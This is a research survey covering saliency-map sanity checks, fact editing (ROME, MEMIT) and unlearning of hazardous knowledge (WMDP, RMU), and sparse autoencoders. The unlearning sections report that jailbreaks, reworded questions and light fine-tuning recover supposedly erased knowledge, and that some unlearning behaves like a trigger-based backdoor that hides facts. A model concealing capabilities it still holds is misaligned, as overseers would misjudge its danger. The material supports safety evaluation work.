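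Everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights. If a map stays the same when those weights are randomized, it depends only on the image and the network's architecture. Such a map can't show whether a network uses the scanner type, because it would look the same either way. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

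They also worked out why edges show up in heat maps of untrained networks. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges.

In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found the same fault in more methods. They tested eight that modify backpropagation, and only DeepLIFT passed. Each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix, and in most of these methods the matrices have no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix that gives the same pattern for every class, differing only in brightness, so the maps for "wolf" and "husky" look alike.

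These tests are null baselines, like the random dictionaries that researchers later used to test sparse autoencoders. Researchers could have run them when guided backpropagation came out in 2014, because every network has random weights before training and the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, dates from 1968.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, claimed that maps from random and trained networks were similar both visually and by measurement. In response, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, showed that the measured similarity came from how the group compared the maps. About 80% of the pixels in a handwritten digit image are black, and integrated gradients with a black reference image always assigns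 them zero. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree on most pixels, whatever the network. The group had also ignored whether values were positive or negative, and restoring the signs reduced the correlation to zero.

*Sanity Checks* reports the comparison both with and without the signs of the attributions, which is why its results for integrated gradients are mixed. Sundararajan and Taly don't defend the maps themselves, and they accept that people look at the maps rather than the numbers and that visualization needs more work.

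Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the result. A digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random network could both highlight it. They built tasks without this problem, such as classifying a pair of photographs when only one determines the label. For an espresso next to a baboon, labeled "espresso", guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on these tasks as clearly as the plain gradient did.

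This shows that guided backpropagation maps can respond to what a network has learned, so the claim that they never do is too strong. But a user with an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether the map reflects the network or just the object's outline. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. They conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods, because both pass careful versions of it.

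Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that a map of pure noise would get an excellent score on a randomisation test, because it changes completely every time. They also argued that a good map should survive some randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, that patch can't affect the network's output, whatever weights the upper layers have. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers had invented layer-wise relevance propagation, which had failed the randomisation test in *When Explanations Lie*.

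Their argument about noise is right, so methods can't be ranked by how much their maps change. But guided backpropagation's worst result still counts against it, because its maps stayed the same even when the lower layers were random too. The randomisation tests work best as a way to reject a method for a particular use, which is how Adebayo and colleagues presented them.

### Removing pixels and retraining

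If a map identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should make the image harder to classify. The trouble with the simple version of this test is that a network may fail just because it has never seen an image full of holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore trained new networks on the altered images, a procedure they called remove-and-retrain. The steps were:

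1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, using the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times, and measure its accuracy.

A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking of the pixels. The controls were a random ranking and one produced by a Sobel filter. The tests covered 18 methods or variants on three large image collections.

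Retraining greatly reduced the loss of accuracy from removing pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the network classified 76.68% of the original test images correctly. When the researchers removed a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining and to 63.53% with it. The earlier deletion tests had therefore mostly measured how badly networks handle images unlike those they were trained on.

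Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random rankings on every dataset and at every level of pixel removal, and no better than the Sobel filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was no improvement. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or using their variance instead of their average, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did well in a later run on small images, while accuracy with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

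Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network differs from the one the map explained. If several pixels carry the same information, the new network can use whichever remain, even if the original relied on the ones that were removed.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a more damaging problem. The shape of the removed area can itself reveal the answer, as a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. A network trained only on the pattern of removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy on small photographs, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Random removal doesn't reveal the answer in this way, so a good map could score worse than random, which undermines the most striking result from remove-and-retrain.

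A later paper proposed filling the holes left by removed pixels with a blend of the surrounding pixels and a little noise, so that their shape is hard to see. Methods can be ranked by removing either the most important or the least important pixels first, and this change raised the correlation between the two rankings from −0.01 to 0.61. When applied to integrated gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad now ranked above its squared and variance versions, the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues had found.

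The corrected test is also biased. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps without using the model, so the blurring couldn't add information about what the model used. Blurring still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons in the original test and 78 of 81 in the corrected one, because it groups the removed pixels into solid blocks, which are harder to fill in than scattered pixels. When they removed 90% of each bird photograph at random, accuracy after retraining was 62% if the removed pixels were scattered and 5% if they formed a single rectangle. This may explain part of Grad-CAM's success, since its maps are smooth by construction.

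### Finding shortcuts nobody knew about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether the maps could detect spurious correlations, the use that had made them attractive. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artificial shortcut to one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They kept only networks that reliably used the shortcut, meaning that adding it to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the shortcut's class. They compared these with normal networks that ignored the shortcut.

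When an image contained the tag, maps from the faulty hand X-ray networks highlighted it. On a scale where 1 is identical, their similarity to an ideal map was about 0.65 for most methods and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But maps from networks that ignored the tag often highlighted it too, and their similarity to the same ideal map was between 0.46 and 0.61. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't be sure that the network was faulty. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

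The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who didn't know about the shortcut gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, so the maps made them warier but not enough to reject it. Among people told to look for shortcuts, the median fell below 3 only for those using TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept the user specifies.

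Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity scores. In a simulated example, the measure meant for images without the shortcut gave ideal maps 0.991 and pure noise 0.996, so it could hardly distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier trained to tell faulty networks from normal ones by their maps. On simple synthetic images, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

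The maps therefore contain information about unknown shortcuts, often in a form people can't see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew to be faulty or normal. A hospital with one network and no list of its faults couldn't train such a classifier, so its staff would have to inspect the maps themselves, as the people in the user study did.

### After the tests

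Researchers soon began applying the tests to their own methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) states its result in its title, and *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports passing both weight randomisation and remove-and-retrain. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still includes weight randomisation as a routine check. A similar correction took place in the same years in work on defending classifiers against adversarial images, which are altered to cause mistakes. Many defences lost most of their measured robustness under stronger evaluation, and reviewers came to expect such evaluation.

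It is harder to say how many people kept using the methods that failed. Researchers still included guided backpropagation in comparisons in 2022, but that doesn't show how often anyone relied on it. Heat maps in general certainly remained in use. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the main ways to explain an image classifier.

Researchers also still judge maps by whether they highlight the right object, though now with more quantitative measures. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined a training method that encourages a network's Grad-CAM map to move with the image when someone flips or crops it. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. The training moved the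 maps towards the tumours, raising the share of scans whose hottest pixel fell inside the tumour from 27.24% to 36.02%.

They then tested whether the highlighted areas affected the network's predictions. Scores were better than before for restoring the highlighted pixels to a blank image (0.78 against 0.73), worse for deleting them from the real image (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and no different for removing whole regions. The maps had become better at locating tumours, but not consistently better at showing what the network used. The distinction matters in this collection because earlier work had shown that a network can identify the type of tumour from parts of the scan outside the tumour.

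The study covers one dataset, one network design and one random seed, and its deletion tests share some of the weaknesses of older deletion tests. The training method was meant to make the maps move more consistently with the image, but the study does not measure whether they did and gives only example pictures.

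## Editing and erasing facts in language models, 2022–2026

Researchers have tried to change the knowledge in language models by overwriting single facts or erasing a whole dangerous subject. They judged the early methods of both kinds mainly by the model's answers to short test questions. In later tests, many edits failed when the model had to produce the answer unaided, and most of the erasure methods tested seem to hide knowledge without removing it from the weights.

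### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model keeps a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on the words "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every activation.
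2. In the second run they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually stops answering "Seattle".
3. The third run has the same noise, but they put back one saved activation, at one layer and one word.

If the answer returns in the third run, the restored activation carried information about the fact. The size of the effect is

P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

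Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

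They then used this idea to build an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. A key k, which stands for the subject, goes in, and a value v = Wk, which stands for what the model knows about it, comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* that the model normally computes for "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and finally replaces W with

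W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common, and including it keeps changes to other facts small.

To measure the edits, Meng and colleagues collected 21,919 false statements in a dataset called CounterFact and used three main scores. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The *paraphrase* score is the same thing for reworded prompts. The *neighbourhood* score checks that similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, keep their true answers. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

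| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

This evaluation was careful for its time, as it included fine-tuning as a simple baseline, and its neighbourhood score exposed damage that an older dataset, zsRE, had missed. Fifteen volunteers compared passages written by edited models and found that ROME's were more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than those from limited fine-tuning. But the three scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can pass all of them without ever producing the new answer.

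### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers. On average it worked best in the middle ones, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects, and they took this to confirm that they had found where the facts were stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether the match held for individual facts. They ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already predicted correctly. They then edited each fact at nine layers and recorded how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

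Tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods, two of them versions of fine-tuning with limited weight changes, and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much of it unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage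 points.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing did help in choosing which word to target, since ROME works better at the last word of the subject's name than elsewhere. But it was a mistake to assume that the place where a fact shows up in the activations is also the best place to change it. Everything needed to test this assumption was available in 2022, and it was tested within a year.

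Some researchers continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced relations to the fifth layer and edited that layer, and *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used tracing to justify editing the first layer of a small two-layer model.

### Consequences, repeated edits and realistic questions

Editing one fact in a language model often leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris may not also move it to France. Meng and colleagues had already noticed a simple version of this problem. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the reversed sentence, which starts with the landmark in Seattle, needs a separate edit. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023)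 tested such consequences on 5,000 edits and found that editing methods failed to change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better.

Repeated edits cause a different problem. ROME was a research tool for changing one fact at a time, and its successor, MEMIT, was meant for changing many. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied both to a model repeatedly. The model gradually lost earlier edits and its ability to do other tasks, then broke down abruptly.

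Even a single edit looks much worse under realistic conditions. The usual test of an edit shows the model each correct word before it predicts the next. If the new answer is "New York City", the model sees "New" before it has to predict "York", even if its own first word was wrong, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest of the answer. A user gets whatever the model writes on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual test with one in which the model had to answer without this help. The table gives the share of edited facts that the model got right, with the usual test first and the realistic one second. QAEdit is a new dataset made from ordinary question-answering collections.

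| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% → 56% | 100% → 87% | 100% → 61% |
| MEND | 97% → 29% | 100% → 48% | 94% → 33% |
| ROME | 96% → 74% | 100% → 84% | 96% → 59% |
| MEMIT | 95% → 69% | 100% → 80% | 93% → 55% |

MEND, the other method in the table, trains a separate network to make the edits. Scores fell on the old datasets as well as the new one, so harder questions can't be the only cause. The drop shows that near-perfect scores came partly from giving the model most of the answer. The ranking also changed, and although ROME was the most reliable method on zsRE, a version of fine-tuning slightly beat it on the other two datasets. The gap was larger for reworded questions on QAEdit, where fine-tuning scored 56% and ROME 41%. Fine-tuning may still not be the better editor overall, because these figures don't cover damage to neighbouring facts, which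 was its main weakness in 2022.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Editing replaces one fact with another, while *unlearning* has the more ambitious goal of removing a whole body of dangerous knowledge. Companies normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the refusals. These jailbreaks could not extract the knowledge if it had been removed from the model.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions test knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, or closely related to it, so that publishing them would not be dangerous. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should get about 25% right.

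The same paper introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It uses two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on ordinary subjects to retain. RMU changes some of the model's weights to reduce

|h′(forget) − c·u|² + α·|h′(retain) − h(retain)|²

Here h and h′ are the activations at a chosen layer before and after the change, u is a fixed random direction and c is a constant. The first term pushes the activations towards a meaningless value on text about the forbidden subject. The second keeps them as they were on all other text, and α balances the two terms.

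RMU lowered scores on WMDP while mostly preserving scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Li and colleagues argued that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They also said RMU "removes hazardous knowledge", and the Center for AI Safety, which led the work, used the same words in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.

RMU's formula does not require removing the facts from the weights, because scrambling the activations is enough to reduce both the first term and the exam score. The low score was convincing because failing an exam is good evidence that a person doesn't know the material. But people who sit an exam normally want to pass, and this model was trained specifically to lower its score.

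Besides the exam results, Li and colleagues reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks could recover the knowledge. But a linear probe reads the activations, which RMU scrambles directly, so it can fail even if the weights still contain the facts. People later jailbroke RMU models by hand, including over several turns of conversation. An appendix to the WMDP paper had already reported that fine-tuning an RMU model on the cybersecurity text restored its performance on those questions, although the model might have been learning the facts afresh. A month before WMDP appeared, Lynch and colleagues had examined a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books and recovered some of the information just by changing the format of the questions.

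### Testing whether facts have left the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began by defining removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had truly removed the date, the final weights would look no different in that world, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the true answer Y is zero:

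I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute whether a real model's weights still contain information after unlearning, so researchers designed a test that would reveal many failures. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't teach the model the held-out facts, so if it answered those correctly again, the information must still have been in the weights.

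"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version: RMU, training the model away from the correct text, and training it on wrong answers. It limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to be kept fell by no more than 5%. The facts to be removed were twentieth-century dates, parts of MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions left after overlapping ones were removed. The study then retrained the unlearned models on some of these facts and tested them on the others, and did the same with the original model for comparison. On facts learned in ordinary training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with all three methods. Much of the accuracy came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to damage the model badly.

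Two controls make this result more convincing. The first used the birthdays of invented people. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the retraining wasn't teaching it the answers. The second used a model known to still contain the facts, because Deeb and Roger had frozen the layers that held them before applying unlearning to the rest. Unlearning lowered its accuracy to 35%, and the test raised it to 83%, which shows that the test can detect hidden knowledge.

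When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, however, two of the three methods seemed to remove most of them, with recovery below 35%. RMU still did badly. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late are more superficial and easier to remove. If so, researchers who fine-tune a model on made-up facts and then test unlearning on them will overestimate how well it works on the knowledge they care about. Deeb and Roger found this exception only because a reviewer asked about duplicate names in the first version of the data. Before they corrected the duplicates, these birthdays had seemed recoverable too.

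A model that passes this test may still contain the information, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if unlearning hid each one in a different way. The test also works only for separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. And removal may be unnecessary when a company runs a model on its own servers and doesn't let users retrain it, since making the knowledge very hard to reach could be safe enough. Deeb and Roger accept this, but point out that resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure and that earlier estimates were too high. They ask researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access, which would have prevented much of the confusion over RMU.

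### The November 2026 re-tests

Two years later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) re-examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the text behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The study, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, is mainly about whether individual neurons are useful for safety work, but this result doesn't depend on the answer.

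The standard exam asks for a letter, A to D. In the most telling measurement, the researchers dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some models scored close to 25% on the letters, about what guessing would give. Yet 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the text of the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

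This test involves no retraining, so it avoids the objection that the researchers might have taught the model something. It also takes so little compute that anyone with an unlearned model could have run it in March 2024. However, a correct answer may be worded more plausibly than the wrong ones, so a model that had never learned the subject might still rank it first fairly often. The right null baseline would be a model trained without the cybersecurity text. The other nine models may still have the knowledge, since this test may miss it too.

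Shone and Dunlap also found that the unlearning that generalised best seems to act like a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's internal computation. That would explain how a method can score very well on the exam while the facts remain in the model.

A week later, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts reached a similar conclusion by testing models' answers. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests could still give it when the questions changed. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, so the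 typical rate was lower.

### Distillation, filtering and removable modules

WMDP remained the usual benchmark after these problems were known. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used its biology questions to test unlearning with sparse autoencoders, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) still treated it as the standard benchmark for dangerous knowledge. Other researchers tried to fix the unlearning methods. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest that knowledge comes back partly because existing methods ignore the embedding layer, which turns words into the numbers that the model's later layers process. Their method edits that layer too.

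In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why changing a model's answers may never be enough to remove an ability. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, which is about the best that training on outputs could achieve, but a little fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. They then used *distillation*, training a new network only on the answers of a model that had been through unlearning. The new network picked up that model's behaviour without its hidden ability. In a variant that needs less computation, the new network starts as a partly randomised copy of the old one. On small artificial tasks, the variant's strongest setting resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

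The most direct approach is to keep the dangerous text out of the training data. Deeb and Roger called this impractical in 2024 because the datasets are so large and the model must be retrained. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, and cites as one reason that unlearning fails after a few steps of fine-tuning.

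Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which directs what a model learns about each of four sensitive fields, including virology and cybersecurity, into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that field about as well as filtering the material out of the training data, and the ability was about as hard to restore by retraining. A company could keep the module for approved users, such as security researchers, and delete it for everyone else.

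The studies that introduced or developed distillation, filtering and GRAM all tested them against retraining, and GRAM was also compared with filtered data, the kind of baseline that the early unlearning work lacked. But resistance to retraining is also a proxy for removal. Deeb and Roger examined a method designed to make fine-tuning harder and still recovered as much accuracy as they got from the original model, so a method can slow retraining without removing anything. The case for removal is stronger with filtering, because a model can't store text it never saw, provided the filter caught that text. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

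## How sparse autoencoders became a leading interpretability tool, 2023–2024

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the activity of a one-layer language model into pieces, called latents, that people could understand. By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on much larger models. They had good evidence that SAE latents were easier to understand than neurons, but very little on whether SAEs did any practical job better than existing methods.

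### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and it became well known. Language models seemed to have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported that one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron is active learns little about what the model is processing.

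Superposition would explain such neurons, because each one would have to help represent several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks can use superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into a layer with fewer numbers than features, and then to recover the list. When each feature was absent from most inputs, the networks learned to store more features than the layer had numbers. Features that share space interfere mainly when they are present together, which seldom happens if each is rare.

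These experiments showed that superposition is possible, but not how common it is in real language models. Many researchers found superposition the most plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons. If neurons are mixtures of overlapping features, researchers should learn the directions of the features from the activations instead of interpreting individual neurons. These directions would form a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons.

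Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition, some of them so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, has to predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with its own correct word. If the neuron is on only in the first situation, the model can predict that word with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three words in the others. Its average loss, the standard measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two situations, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated situations.

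Bricken and colleagues concluded that they would have to untangle models after training. But the example also weakens the original argument, because it shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In 2026 other researchers questioned whether neurons are as polysemantic as previously thought.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation vector a from one place in a language model. Its *encoder* computes a number for each latent,

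fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·a + bᵢ)

and its *decoder* uses these numbers to rebuild the activation vector from the dictionary's directions:

â = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the weights w, the constants b and the directions d to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over billions of activation vectors:

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding. The other term, the *sparsity penalty*, pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets its strength. Each direction d has length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the f's tiny and the directions long. Training requires no labeled data.

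Here is an example with activation vectors of two numbers and a dictionary of three latents, whose directions point 120° apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

In this example, the encoder's weights equal these directions and all the constants are zero. If the first concept is present with strength 4, the activation vector is (4, 0). The encoder computes 4 for the first latent and −2 for each of the others, which are then set to zero. The decoder returns (4, 0) exactly, so the reconstruction error is 0. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.4, which is also the total. The SAE has identified which of the three concepts is present from an activation vector of two numbers.

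If the second concept is also present, with strength 2, the activation vector becomes (3, 1.73), and the encoder computes 3 for the first latent and zero for the other two. It misses the second concept and underestimates the first, and the squared error is 3. With so few dimensions, the method works only if concepts rarely occur together. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, which leaves room for many directions that barely overlap.

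The penalty also causes shrinkage, which makes outputs slightly too small. In the first case, an output of 3.95 gives a lower total than 4 because it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. OpenAI's researchers avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input. Google DeepMind gave each latent a learned threshold and penalised the number of active latents instead of their size.

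Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects which concepts appear. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of about 1 million entries split into two latents at 4 million entries and eleven at 34 million. A larger dictionary can therefore split existing concepts as well as add missing ones.

A person or a language model labels a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Researchers can then check the description by changing the latent's value while the model runs. When Anthropic's researchers held one latent at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

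### What the standard metrics leave out

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found none that was satisfactory. They relied on reading latents by hand and on several indirect measures. The indirect measures below became common.

The *number of active latents* is the average number of latents above zero per token. If it is low, a person could in principle read the whole description of an activation vector. The average does not show whether the latents mean anything.

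*Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It counts every part of the activation equally, whether or not the model uses it, so an SAE could score well while leaving out something small but important. Korznikov and colleagues later showed on artificial data that an SAE could score well and still miss most of the features.

*Loss recovered* measures how well the language model works with the rebuilt activations. Researchers put â in place of a, record the model's loss, and compare this with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

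loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 2.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and rises to 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE has then recovered 95% of the loss. The score is high mainly because replacing the activations with zeros damages the model so badly. A loss of 3, which would belong to a far weaker model, would still score 90%.

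The *automated interpretability score* is the correlation between a latent's real activity on new text and the activity that a language model predicts from a description of the latent. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warned that OpenAI's original version of this score is too high for broad descriptions. For example, one latent was active only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" scored well. They expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grew and latents became more specific. The score is also calculated for one latent at a time, so it doesn't measure what the dictionary has missed, and Heap and colleagues later found that it often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones.

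### The one-layer model

The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, and focused on the one with 4,096 latents. They credit other groups with developing the same approach independently, including Cunningham and colleagues, who had just published results on models with several layers.

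One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% where it was most active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of foreign languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting point, had a latent that correlated with the first at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking examples that were easy to check, including this one.

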